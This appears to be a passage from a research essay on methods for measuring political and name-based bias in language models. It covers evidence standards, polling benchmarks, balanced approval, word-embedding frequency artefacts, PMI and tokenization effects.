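Under the evidence standard, a model can accurately describe differences between people without being biased. Peterson's study shows how to apply this standard, though it tests news outlets rather than politicians. He tested six models from 2024 by giving them statements of intent, such as a user's plan to promote an outlet on social media, and hostile versions of those statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the six, coded each reply as praise (1), neutral (0) or criticism (−1), and Peterson reversed the codes for the hostile statements. He then compared the scores with ratings of each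 outlet's political position and reliability from the company Ad Fontes Media.

The models praised right-leaning outlets slightly less overall, with a correlation of −0.05. But those outlets also tended to have lower reliability ratings (a correlation of −0.48), so the models might have been responding to reliability. Peterson used a regression to estimate how praise varied with politics among outlets of equal reliability. Politics then had no statistically significant effect in three of the six models. In Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 32B, it had a small but statistically significant effect against right-leaning outlets. All six models tended to give more reliable outlets more praise, though the effect wasn't statistically significant for Mixtral.

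When Peterson replaced the political ratings with those of another company, AllSides, the effect of politics disappeared for Gemini but remained for Llama and Qwen. For Llama, it was now larger than the effect of reliability. His data therefore support the view that a gap between left and right can largely reflect quality, but they don't rule out political bias in Llama and Qwen.

This approach is only as good as the evidence ratings. If Ad Fontes raters had unfairly marked down right-leaning outlets, adjusting for their ratings would hide the same unfairness in the models. Peterson acknowledges that neither company's method is fully open to replication, and the two companies placed three outlets on opposite sides of the political centre. Ratings of politicians' honesty that all parties accept would be even harder to find.

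The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) combines both standards by recommending that AI systems produce accurate, fact-based content while staying neutral on lawful "normative views". This would work reasonably well for "convicted", which is factual, and for "inspiring", which is mostly a matter of taste. But many words in association probes mix fact with judgment. Two people could agree on every detail of Brook's dealings with lobbyists and still disagree about whether Brook is corrupt. For such words, evidence can show that some scores are unreasonable but not that any one score is correct, so premise 3 is easier to defend for a large gap than for a small one.

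### Public opinion as a yardstick

Polls offer a reference point that doesn't depend on the researcher's opinion of the candidates. They are also the right standard for words like "popular", which describe what the public thinks, but most voters can be wrong about whether a politician is honest. Opinion also varies between countries and from month to month. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that researchers often compare models with the distribution of human opinion without arguing that this distribution is neutral.

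*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compares the predictions of nine model configurations, some with web access, against five polls from the 2024 US presidential race, taken between July and October. The predictions come from the daily responses that Cen, Ilyas and colleagues collected, but they answer a different set of prompts from the ones about adjectives. These prompts told each model to predict what percentage of voters in an exit poll would have a favourable or unfavourable opinion of a candidate.

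All nine models overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 percentage points above the polls' average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Web access didn't reliably help. The errors for Trump were smaller, mostly 5 to 10 points. Predictions for him were lower than the Quinnipiac and Gallup results but higher than those from Ipsos, ABC/Ipsos and CNN.

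The Quinnipiac and ABC/Ipsos polls both ran from 23 to 27 August, yet the models' predictions for Trump were too low compared with one and too high compared with the other. Quinnipiac interviewed likely voters and ABC/Ipsos interviewed all adults. Neither group quite matches the one in the prompt, which was people who would go on to vote. Such a mismatch could easily contribute to an error of five points, but it is unlikely to explain predictions above 80% for Harris when polls showed voters split almost evenly.

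The result for Harris looks like a lean to the left, but Parikh and colleagues stress that they measured what models predict about voters, which can differ from how the models evaluate a candidate. A model could predict that most voters like Harris and still describe her as incompetent. In the adjective data from the same project, Harris and Trump scored about the same on "competent" and "trustworthy". The polling error is therefore good evidence that the models misjudged Harris's popularity, but much weaker evidence that they favoured her. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the training text may have overrepresented some media or online communities. They also note that some models refused to make predictions, so the remaining models may be unusually willing to give confident figures.

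Close agreement with the polls wouldn't have shown that the models were fair either. A model may match a poll because its training text or a web search included the result. Peterson raises the same concern about another of his experiments, in which models' praise for everyday actions correlated with human moral ratings at 0.65 to 0.81. The ratings had been public since at least 2021, so developers may have trained the models on them. A model can also match a poll because its errors cancel out. Parikh and colleagues suspect this happened when the models came closer to the polls on the share of people with no opinion of Harris, and they don't count it as a success. If voters are misinformed about a candidate, a model that agrees with them will be too.

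Public judgment can also serve as a yardstick for the answer instead of the politician. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that gets the highest approval it can from opposing groups while keeping their approval equal. Suppose Adams's supporters and opponents rate three possible answers to a question about him:

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
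| Flattering description | 85% | 25% |
| Description with both sides' views | 70% | 68% |
| Refusal | 35% | 35% |

The refusal is perfectly balanced, but it is excluded because both groups prefer the two-sided description. Of the remaining answers, the two-sided description has the smallest gap, so it is the most neutral.

In a study of 7,434 Americans and 20 policy issues, Stray and colleagues found that answers with a short paragraph for each side met this definition most often. Average approval differed by less than 5 percentage points between the sides. People who disagree strongly about an issue can therefore agree on what makes a good answer.

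The definition less clearly suits named people. Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values, such as whether to support carbon taxes, over disputes about facts. A description of Adams may have to include a criminal conviction, and his supporters might disapprove of an accurate sentence about it. Maximising balanced approval could then reward a model for downplaying the conviction.

### Reliance on a name

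Suppose an article reports that auditors checked a politician's accounts and found no money missing, and a model is asked whether any was missing. If the model answers correctly when the article is about Adams but incorrectly when it is about Brook, the name has affected an answer that the text settles. A researcher can see that this is a mistake without knowing anything about either politician, which is the best argument for using reliance on a name as a standard for bias.

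Blodgett and colleagues quote a similar principle from research on social groups, that text classifiers should rely on the meaning of a sentence rather than on identity words in it such as "gay" or "black". They cite the paper it comes from as an example that does include normative reasoning, because it contains a claim about what models should do.

Many questions can't be answered from the text alone, which limits this kind of test. If an article reports only that Brook has promised to publish the accounts, and a user asks whether this is likely to happen, ignoring the name would make the answer worse, because Brook has a history of broken promises. A model could also pass every test of this kind and still give an unfair account of Brook when a user asks who Brook is.

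### Comparing models with one another

Buyl and colleagues draw on philosophers including Michel Foucault and Chantal Mouffe for their view that no position is neutral. Comparing models is useful to someone choosing between them, even if nobody can agree on which is right. Buyl and colleagues also worry that governments could abuse a power to enforce neutrality, and would rather regulators require transparency and prevent a few companies from dominating.

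Comparing models with each other cannot detect errors that all of them share. If every model has learned the same false rumour about Brook, their scores will be similar and the comparison will show no problem. The result also depends on which models the researcher includes.

Peterson's test for favouritism towards leaders from a model's home country has a similar limitation. The 398 people on his list were mostly heads of state and government in June 2024, plus a few others such as Trump, who was then out of office. For each person, he wrote five statements in which a user planned to support them and five in which the user planned to oppose them, and he scored the replies as he did for news outlets. Four of the six models came from American companies, one from a French company and one from a Chinese one.

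The models largely agreed about which leaders deserved praise and which deserved criticism. Peterson found no statistically significant home-country effect (estimate 0.048, standard error 0.049, p = 0.324). This estimate means that the odds of a more favourable response were about 5% higher for leaders from the model's own country. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% lower to 15% higher, so the data are compatible with no favouritism or a modest amount.

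Peterson cautions that there were few cases in which a leader and a model came from the same country, and that favouring a country needn't mean favouring its current government. He also adjusted for general differences in how the models treated leaders of each state. This sensibly keeps high scores for a widely admired government from looking like national favouritism, but it also means that the test largely compares home models with foreign models on the same leaders. If all six models rated American presidents too favourably, the adjustment would remove most of that shared bias from the results.

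The null result also has to be weighed against the FavScore study, in which both Chinese models rated Xi Jinping among their five highest leaders. The two findings are compatible because Peterson averaged over all home-country leaders and used an older version of Qwen, while the later FavScore result concerns a single leader and uses direct questions about approval.

### Four hard cases

All eight models in the FavScore study rated democratic leaders higher than autocrats on average. This fails the standard of equal treatment, but a comparison between the models would show only that some gaps were larger than others. Polls are a doubtful guide because people living under an autocrat may be afraid to criticise him. Under the evidence standard, whether a low score is fair depends on what is being rated. A low score on respect for rights is justified for an autocrat who jails journalists, but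 a low score on getting things done would be hard to justify if he builds railways on time.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe their subject as political bias, but they don't seem to regard equal scores as the ideal. They hope for models "better aligned with diverse and democratic human values". In a separate test, they asked the same models to name a role model for each of 222 nationalities. On average, about 36% of the political figures named in English were authoritarian, compared with 42% in Mandarin. These figures included Bashar al-Assad of Syria. The researchers warn that such answers could legitimize authoritarian figures. A preference for democracy is a reasonable standard, but readers who don't know it is being used could take any gap between the two groups as a fault.

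**Two politicians with the same convictions but unequal scores.** Suppose courts convicted Adams and Brook of the same offence, involving similar sums, and the model assigns "corrupt" to Brook in 90% of runs. The matching convictions remove the most obvious justification for the gap, but there could be others. For example, Adams may have confessed and repaid the money, while Brook faces three more investigations. The researcher should also check whether the model has information about Adams's conviction. If it doesn't, the score is still too favourable to Adams, but the cause is missing information. Polls could make the gap look accurate if voters have forgiven Adams. A better-controlled test is to give the model the same court summary under each name and ask how serious the offence was.

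In the version of the example where Brook faces a hostile newspaper owner and two inquiries found nothing, a model can score Brook low by accurately reporting what a slanted press says. Lin warns against treating a slant in the training text as a stable attitude of the model, and notes that repeating the test doesn't help, because a consistent slant produces consistent scores. So a low score doesn't show that the model dislikes Brook. The model's answers may still be unfair to Brook, and they mislead users whatever the cause. If voters read the same newspapers, polls will match the model's scores and make it look unbiased.

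The answer format also matters. If most newspapers falsely describe Brook as corrupt, an accurate answer would attribute the description to the newspapers. A prompt that requires one name after each adjective doesn't allow that answer.

A model that rates everyone the same satisfies equal treatment but fails the evidence standard whenever people's records differ. Similarly, Fisher and colleagues argue that presenting opposing views equally can make a poorly supported view look as credible as a well-supported one, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.

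The model could instead refuse to rate anyone. Fisher and colleagues consider refusal clear and fair but unhelpful, and they point out that refusing on only one side would itself be biased. Giving related facts instead of a judgment can still imply one. In their example, a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and a model that replies with the current share may appear to endorse it. Similarly, a model that answers a question about Brook's honesty by mentioning only the acquittals, or only the accusations, gives the user a fairly strong hint about whether Brook is honest.

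## Name frequency as a source of false bias

Brook can also get a low score when nobody has written anything bad about Brook. In older tests based on word vectors, a rare name alone could lower the score. This fault is well documented and is the main reason to suspect that name frequency distorts newer probes too, but there is little evidence that it does so in current chat models.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

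The fault was discovered in the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues built as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test. Their word embeddings, also called word vectors, had about 300 numbers each, which a program called GloVe had computed from 840 billion tokens of web text.

WEAT compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To calculate it, multiply the first number of one vector by the first number of the other, do the same for the second numbers and so on, add up the products, and divide the total by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The association of a single name is then:

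s = (average cosine with the good words) − (average cosine with the bad words)

Suppose the vectors for Adams and Brook have these cosines with four trait words:

| | honest | capable | corrupt | weak | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 |
| Brook | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10 |

The full test compares two sets of names. Its effect size is:

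d = (average s in the first set − average s in the second set) / (standard deviation of s across all the names)

A permutation test then regroups the names and finds how often the regrouped sets differ by more than the real ones. For 32 European American and 32 African American first names, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.41, out of a maximum of 2, with the European American names closer to the pleasant words.

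The formula doesn't work for a pair of politicians. With one name in each set, d is always 2 or −2 unless the scores are exactly equal. Here the scores differ by 0.40 and have a standard deviation of 0.20, but scores that differed by 0.04 would have a standard deviation of 0.02 and give the same d. The permutation test fails too, because there are only two ways to assign two names to the two sets. A researcher would have to report s itself.

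Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early version of the study, noted two more limits that matter for named people. The vectors covered only single words, so a full name had none. Each word also had one fixed vector, so the vector for "Brook" would mix the politician with other people called Brook and with places such as Stony Brook.

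The effect size is relative, like the forced pairing score. In the original study, young people's names scored as more pleasant than old people's names, with an effect size of 1.21. *ML-EAT* (2024) examined the cosines behind that figure and found that both sets of names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones.

### How rarity can turn into a bad score

Caliskan and colleagues dropped some African American names because they were too rare in the web text. They then dropped the same number of European American names at random, which kept the sets equal in size but did not match the remaining names by frequency.

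Word vectors tend to place common words near other common words, and rare words apart from them. People also use positive words more often than negative ones. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) argued that these two patterns together can move a rare name towards negative words, regardless of what people write about anyone with that name.

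In a toy example of how name frequency can create false bias, each word's vector has two numbers. The first reflects how favourable the word's contexts are, and the second reflects how common the word is. The individual numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings.

- "honest" is (2, 1): favourable and fairly common.
- "corrupt" is (−2, −1): unfavourable and fairly rare.
- Adams is (0, 2): neutral contexts, common name.
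- Brook is (0, −2): neutral contexts, rare name.

Adams's cosine with "honest" is (0 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (2 × √5) = 0.45, and with "corrupt" it is −0.45, so s is about 0.89. The same calculation gives −0.89 for Brook. The text about both politicians was neutral, and the whole gap between their scores comes from the second number in each politician's vector.

van Loon and colleagues found what looks like this artefact, meaning a result that the method produces by itself, in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas, posted between 2010 and 2014. They first trained word vectors on a mixed sample of about a million tweets from all the areas. For each area they then continued the training on 500,000 local tweets and ran WEAT on the result, using Black and White first names. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores. A high score was supposed to mean that people in the area wrote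 about Black people more negatively.

They compared the scores with five other measures of racial attitudes or separation. The coefficients in the table are standardised, so 0.23 means that an area one standard deviation higher on WEAT averaged 0.23 standard deviations higher on the other measure.

| Controlling for | Implicit bias (reaction times) | Explicit bias (reported warmth) | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
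|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five links were still statistically significant after standard controls, including poverty, population, education and region. But when van Loon and colleagues also controlled for how often the Black names on the list occurred relative to the White ones, none was significant. They argue that people tweet Black names less often where few Black Americans live, that rarity raises the WEAT score, and that the share of Black residents is also related to the other measures. The negative signs were already a reason to doubt the links, since they mean that areas with more racial resentment had lower scores for anti-Black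 language.

van Loon and colleagues call the WEAT result a complete artefact, which is a little stronger than the table supports. The coefficient for segregation fell only from −0.19 to −0.12. With 214 areas, each coefficient has a margin of error of at least 0.13 or so in either direction, so a weak real link with implicit bias could remain. Still, most of the apparent success of the test had a much duller explanation than racist language.

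### Text with the meaning removed

A regression can't prove that frequency caused the scores, because rare names might really appear near more negative words. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) ruled out real associations as an explanation for gender bias scores by shuffling all the words in five copies of English Wikipedia. Each word occurred as often as before, but its neighbours were random, so no word could have a real association with men or women.

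Vectors trained on the shuffled text nevertheless showed gender bias. Common words leaned male with both GloVe and skip-gram, another widely used method, and rare words leaned female with GloVe. In the original text, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million, and shuffling preserves that imbalance. The measured gender bias probably comes from this difference in frequency.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, found the same kind of dependence in shuffled text with all 78 combinations of methods and settings they tried. They suggest that it arises during training, because common words in shuffled text have such a broad mix of neighbours that little except frequency distinguishes them from each other, and their vectors become alike.

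They then randomly deleted Wikipedia sentences containing "he" until about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences remained, while "she" stayed at over three million. Random deletion leaves the typical contexts of "he" the same, so a sound measure of bias should hardly change. But in GloVe, once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". The pairs African–European and rich–poor gave similar results.

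The last of those conditions is close to the case of Adams, whose name occurs a million times, and Brook, whose name occurs ten thousand times. The error can go in either direction, though. In GloVe, common words moved towards the more common of the two words being compared, and rare words towards the rarer one. Adams would look better than Brook if the researcher's good words were common and the bad ones rare, but would presumably look worse if the bad words were common, such as "weak", and the good ones rare, such as "magnanimous". In another method, FastText, every word leaned female once "he" was rare enough, so the ranking of words would be more informative than the sign of any one score.

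### Rare names in the first contextual models

Those experiments all used fixed vectors. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, looked for a frequency effect in four early contextual models, BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They counted how often 3,757 US first names appeared in copies or approximations of the models' training text, then gave each name an association score using the sentence "This person's name is" followed by the name.

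The table shows the rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness among the names of minority racial groups. A positive correlation means that rarer names tended to be less pleasant.

| Model | With 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words | With 8 of each |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.492 | −0.021 |
| GPT-2 | −0.011 | −0.022 |
| T5 | 0.020 | 0.229 |
| XLNet | −0.139 | 0.020 |

The paper's summary reports the figure of 0.492, but the effect disappeared in the same model with the shorter word list. Rare names do not consistently score badly across the table. Higher frequency could also strengthen a stereotype. In BERT, common female names were linked more closely with family, as opposed to career, than rare ones were (a correlation of −0.553).

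A more consistent result was that the vectors of rare names changed less from one sentence to another. Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor" and replaced it with each of the other names in turn. In the layers they report, the correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its vectors across sentences ranged from −0.523 to −0.763. If this carries over to politicians, a model might respond less to what an article reports about Brook than to what one reports about Adams. They did not test this, because they removed sentences about public figures such as Taylor Swift.

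They interpreted the pattern as overfitting, meaning that the models had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts in which they had occurred. They based this partly on a second measurement, of how far each name's vector moved from its starting point inside the model. Wolfe (2022) withdrew that result in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* after finding a bug in the code. The withdrawal weakens the overfitting explanation but does not affect the finding of similarity across sentences.

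### Regression and its price

The obvious correction is the one van Loon and colleagues used. Applied to politicians, it would take scores for many people and fit a line:

score = a + b × log(name frequency) + remainder

Suppose the line predicts 0.28 for a name as common as Adams and −0.12 for one as rare as Brook. Their actual scores of 0.30 and −0.10 are each 0.02 above the prediction, so adjusting for name frequency removes the gap between them.

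The calculation needs a good estimate of frequency, but developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text. Counting the bare name is also not the same as counting training exposure. The correction can also remove too much. If good politicians earn more coverage, part of the link between frequency and a good score is deserved, and the regression removes that part along with the artefact.

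Valentini, Sosa and colleagues suggest balancing word frequencies instead, either by choosing words that are about equally common or by duplicating documents before training. Neither method helps much when testing a chat model on specific politicians, because their names are fixed and the model has already been trained.

### Counting words near the name

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, avoids word vectors altogether. It compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

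PMI(word, name) = log [ P(word and name together) / (P(word) × P(name)) ]

Subtracting Brook's PMI from Adams's leaves a simpler quantity:

log [ P(word near Adams) / P(word near Brook) ]

P(word near Adams) is the share of mentions of Adams that have the word nearby. Suppose Adams is mentioned a million times, 2,000 of them near "corrupt", and Brook is mentioned ten thousand times, 40 of them near "corrupt". The raw counts make Adams look far worse, but the rates are 0.2% for Adams and 0.4% for Brook. The base-2 logarithm of Adams's rate divided by Brook's is −1, which means that "corrupt" is twice as likely to occur near a mention of Brook.

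When Valentini and colleagues measured gender bias this way, the average was roughly the same for common and rare words, in both normal and shuffled text. It leaned slightly towards male throughout.

PMI is unreliable for rare names because there are few co-occurrences to count. Suppose "brilliant" occurs 200 times near Adams. At the same rate it would occur twice near Brook, but chance could easily make that none, one or four. PMI uses a logarithm, which is undefined at zero, so researchers add a small constant to the counts. The table uses 0.01, as Valentini and colleagues did.

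| Times "brilliant" occurs near Brook | Score (positive favours Adams) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 |
| 4 | −1.0 |

One missing sentence moves the score from 1.0 to 7.6. If the researcher added 1 instead of 0.01, a count of zero would give a score of 1.0, so the choice of constant can affect the score more than anything in the text. PMI also misses indirect evidence. If writers call Brook "gifted" but never "brilliant", the count for "brilliant" is still zero.

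In this form, PMI describes a body of text rather than a model. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) used it to measure how strongly the words that models generated next to the names of about 250,000 politicians were associated with each gender. In English, words such as "hysterical" and "fragile" were associated with women, and "fascist" and "bolshevik" with men. The paper found no pattern for politicians of other genders, probably because they made up only about 0.025% of the names.

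A researcher studying Brook could get around the shortage by having a model generate thousands of descriptions, which would make the counts stable. But PMI would then correct for the number of descriptions rather than the frequency of the name, so any effect that the name's rarity had on the model during training would remain.

### Subtracting a neutral prompt

The frequency of the adjectives can also distort tests that read a model's probabilities directly. A model may give "good" a higher probability than "venal" after almost any name because "good" is a more common word. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traced part of this effect in earlier models to a fixed adjustment near the end of the computation, which moves predictions towards word frequencies in ordinary text. The adjustment had less effect in larger models.

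The usual remedy is to compare each probability with the one after a neutral prompt:

corrected score = log P(word after "Brook is") − log P(word after "This politician is")

Here are some invented figures, again with logarithms to base 2:

| Word | After "Brook is" | After "This politician is" | Plain difference | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2.0% | 2.5% | −0.5 points | −0.3 |
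| corrupt | 0.4% | 0.2% | +0.2 points | +1.0 |

Before the correction, "good" looks like the model's strongest association with Brook. Afterwards, "corrupt" stands out because Brook's name doubles its probability. Subtracting the percentages also works, but common words then tend to produce the largest differences.

The choice of neutral prompt affects the result. If a model gives "corrupt" a high probability after "This politician is", an equally high probability for Brook will look normal, but it might look like bias when compared with "This person is". The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every chat service provides.

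A more basic limit is that this corrects for the adjective's frequency but not the name's. When comparing Adams with Brook on the same word, the researcher subtracts the same neutral probability from both scores, so the gap between them doesn't change. Correcting for a rare name requires a baseline from other rare names.

### Names split into several tokens

Rare names are also more likely than common ones to reach a model in pieces. In Wolfe and Caliskan's study, the correlation between a name's frequency and whether it was a single token ranged from 0.630 in T5 to 0.835 in BERT. One version of BERT splits "Narendra Modi" into "na", "ren", "dra", "mod" and "i". Tests that need one vector per name must then combine the pieces' vectors, usually by averaging, even though the same pieces also occur in unrelated words.

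In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tried to separate the effect of splitting a name into several tokens from the effect of the name's frequency. In their example, a model may read Emily as one token but Emilee as two, "Emi" and "lee". Of almost half a million first names in Florida's voter records, 23,095 were a single token in at least one of 12 tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, and only 4,052 were a single token in all 12.

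The researchers formed 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one name split into two or three tokens. They matched the names in each pair on features including length, associated race and gender, and frequency in the voter records. They put the names into prompts about a fellowship, a job, a medical assessment and a loan, and measured the probabilities of relevant adjectives partway through the computation in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B. The score was the sum of these probabilities, weighted so that "excellent" counted for more than "promising".

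Averaged over the models, whole names scored higher in all four settings, with gaps from 0.051 for the loan to 0.131 for the fellowship. Qwen had by far the largest gaps. Llama's were small, and Ministral scored whole names lower for loans. Whole names seem to have made whichever idea the prompt was about more available, not just praise, since a higher score in the medical setting meant more concern, with words such as "worried" and "ill".

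By the output stage, the fellowship gap had shrunk, the gaps for hiring and medical concern had reversed, and only the loan gap was still positive. An association probe based on written answers might therefore find no gap, or the reverse of the one inside the model. Nayeem and Rafiei also shifted the names' internal numbers along the direction that separates favourable from unfavourable adjectives, and this changed the models' later choices. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary splitting moves names far enough along that direction to change an answer.

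The pairs don't completely isolate the effect of splitting either. Voter records show how many people in Florida have a particular name, but nobody outside the developers knows how often it appeared in the models' training data. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge this and don't claim that splitting alone causes the gaps.

Their study includes a baseline that a neutral prompt can't supply. They measured the average gap between whole and split names in half of the pairs and subtracted it from the gaps in the other half. This reduced the average gap by 97% for the fellowship, 88% for hiring and for medical concern, and 73% for the loan. A researcher could do the same for Brook, using other politicians' names that are equally rare and split into as many pieces. But subtracting the same number from every pair shifts the average without reducing the differences between pairs, so any effect peculiar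 to the name "Brook" would remain in Brook's score.

### Does the artefact survive in current chat models?

Word frequency still affects newer models. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one statement follows from another. They were right more often when the word frequencies in an example fitted the usual pattern than when they didn't. That task is very different from giving an opinion of a senator, though, and the studies that do involve names have conflicting results.

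Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had five small open models choose which of two first names better fitted a sentence such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025". Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to prefer names that more American parents had chosen, although the effect was close to zero for the Llama model. The number of tokens in a name made no visible difference. The order of the names mattered far more than their popularity, and the models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to pick the name listed first as the one listed second. All the names came from lists of the 500 most popular, so none was really rare. The result suggests that a common name may be a slightly more likely answer in a forced pairing task, but it doesn't show that common names attract praise, because filling out taxes is neither good nor bad.

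The frequency effect mostly did not appear in a test of larger models that used an evaluative question. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, lists of ten mainland Chinese and ten Taiwanese names and told them to pick the employee who seemed best qualified. Most of the models favoured Taiwanese names. For most of the models, a name's frequency in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, was not significantly linked to how often the model chose it. Lyu and colleagues point instead to preferences for particular written characters and to the way the models split the names into tokens. The token explanation conflicts with the null result on tokens from Bhetwal and colleagues, but the effect of tokens may differ between Chinese names and English first names.

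*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers weaker evidence on whether rare names lower scores. Four chat models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, gave average scores of 7.54 under Anglo names, 7.61 under Latino names and 7.63 under Arabic names, and the differences weren't statistically significant. If rarity in English text lowered scores much, Anglo names should have scored highest. But the study varied the names' origin without measuring their frequency, and training against ethnic bias could have hidden an effect.

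None of these studies concerns public figures, whose names carry information of their own. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* that earlier models associated some first names with a famous person, so their continuations of "Donald is a" differed substantially from those for other names. A politician who shares a name with someone notorious could score worse for that reason, however common the name is.

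Nobody appears to have tested directly whether the frequency artefact affects the scores of named politicians in current chat models. A test could follow the work on word vectors. A researcher could write neutral articles about invented politicians and continue training an open model on them, including the articles about one politician ten times and those about another a thousand times. A second run would swap the names. In each run, the model would then receive the usual training on human feedback before answering the probes. If it still associated the more frequent name with more of the good words in both runs, frequency would be the cause, because nothing else in the articles would favour that name.

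## Prominence in the training data

Training a model on extra articles about an invented politician increases both how often the name appears and how much the model can learn about the person. For real politicians, these two often don't increase together. A person's fame outside the training text can differ from both. Salience, which is how readily a model recognises or mentions a person regardless of whether the output is favourable, can also differ from both.

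### Four ways to be well known

Each of these pairs of invented politicians differs in one respect and is alike in the other three.

- Name frequency differs between Ann Baker and Ann Quennell. A model's training text refers to each of them 50,000 times, but thousands of other people share the name Baker.
- Training exposure differs between two ministers who share the surname Baker and get the same number of Wikipedia page views. One gave most of her interviews to newspapers that block the developer's web crawler, so the training text refers to her much less often. The model still recognises both at once.
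- Prominence differs between two backbenchers who appeared equally often in the text that a developer collected up to December 2024. One became prime minister in 2025 and now gets a hundred times as many page views, but the model hasn't changed.
- Salience differs between two senators with equally common names, equal exposure and equal page views. The developer has trained the model not to discuss people who face criminal charges, and one of the two faces charges.

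Real people rarely match this closely. Hillary Clinton and Robert Mueller, who led the inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 US election, appear in the media about equally often. Shwartz and colleagues list about 374,000 mentions for her and 322,000 for him. But Robert was the third most common male first name in the 1990 US census, while Hillary ranked 788th among female names. Given only "Hillary", the 2019 model GPT-2 XL gave "Clinton" an 81% probability of being the next word. Given only "Robert", its most likely continuation led to Robert B. Reich, a former labour secretary, at 2%. After "A new report from CNN says that Robert", the probability of "Mueller" was 82%. So a probe that uses only part of a name can miss a strong association the model has learned with the full name.

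Salience can also change while exposure stays fixed. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, told models to list every fact they could about the subjects of 500 Wikipedia articles. Claude Opus 4.6 listed nothing for 90 of them at its low reasoning setting, but for only 15 at its high setting. In a test by category, GPT-5.4 listed nothing for 32 of 100 people, and for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the model was abstaining, possibly because of safety training, rather than lacking the knowledge. A neutral score for Brook could therefore reflect a learned tendency to avoid discussing people.

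### Measuring exposure directly

Researchers usually have to estimate how often a model encountered a subject in training. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted these appearances directly. They used two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The full training text for both is public and totals 7.4 trillion tokens.

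The researchers randomly drew 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, works of art and products) from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, then counted how often each entity occurred under its name or any remaining alias. They kept the 200 entities of each type with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest, 2,000 in all.

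They compared these counts with Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to December 2024, when the training text ends. They also collected two kinds of judgement from the models. For one, each model rated an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000 three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. For the other, the model said which of two entities was more popular, with the majority of three answers deciding. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, then turned these comparisons into a ranking by giving every entity a strength:

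P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The table shows rank correlations with exposure. A value of 1 means the two measures put the entities in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The last three columns show averages across all five types.

| Measure | People: all 400 | People: 200 obscure | People: 200 famous | Five types: all | Five types: obscure | Five types: famous |
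|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Rating, 7B model | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Rating, 32B model | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Comparison, 7B model | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Comparison, 32B model | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

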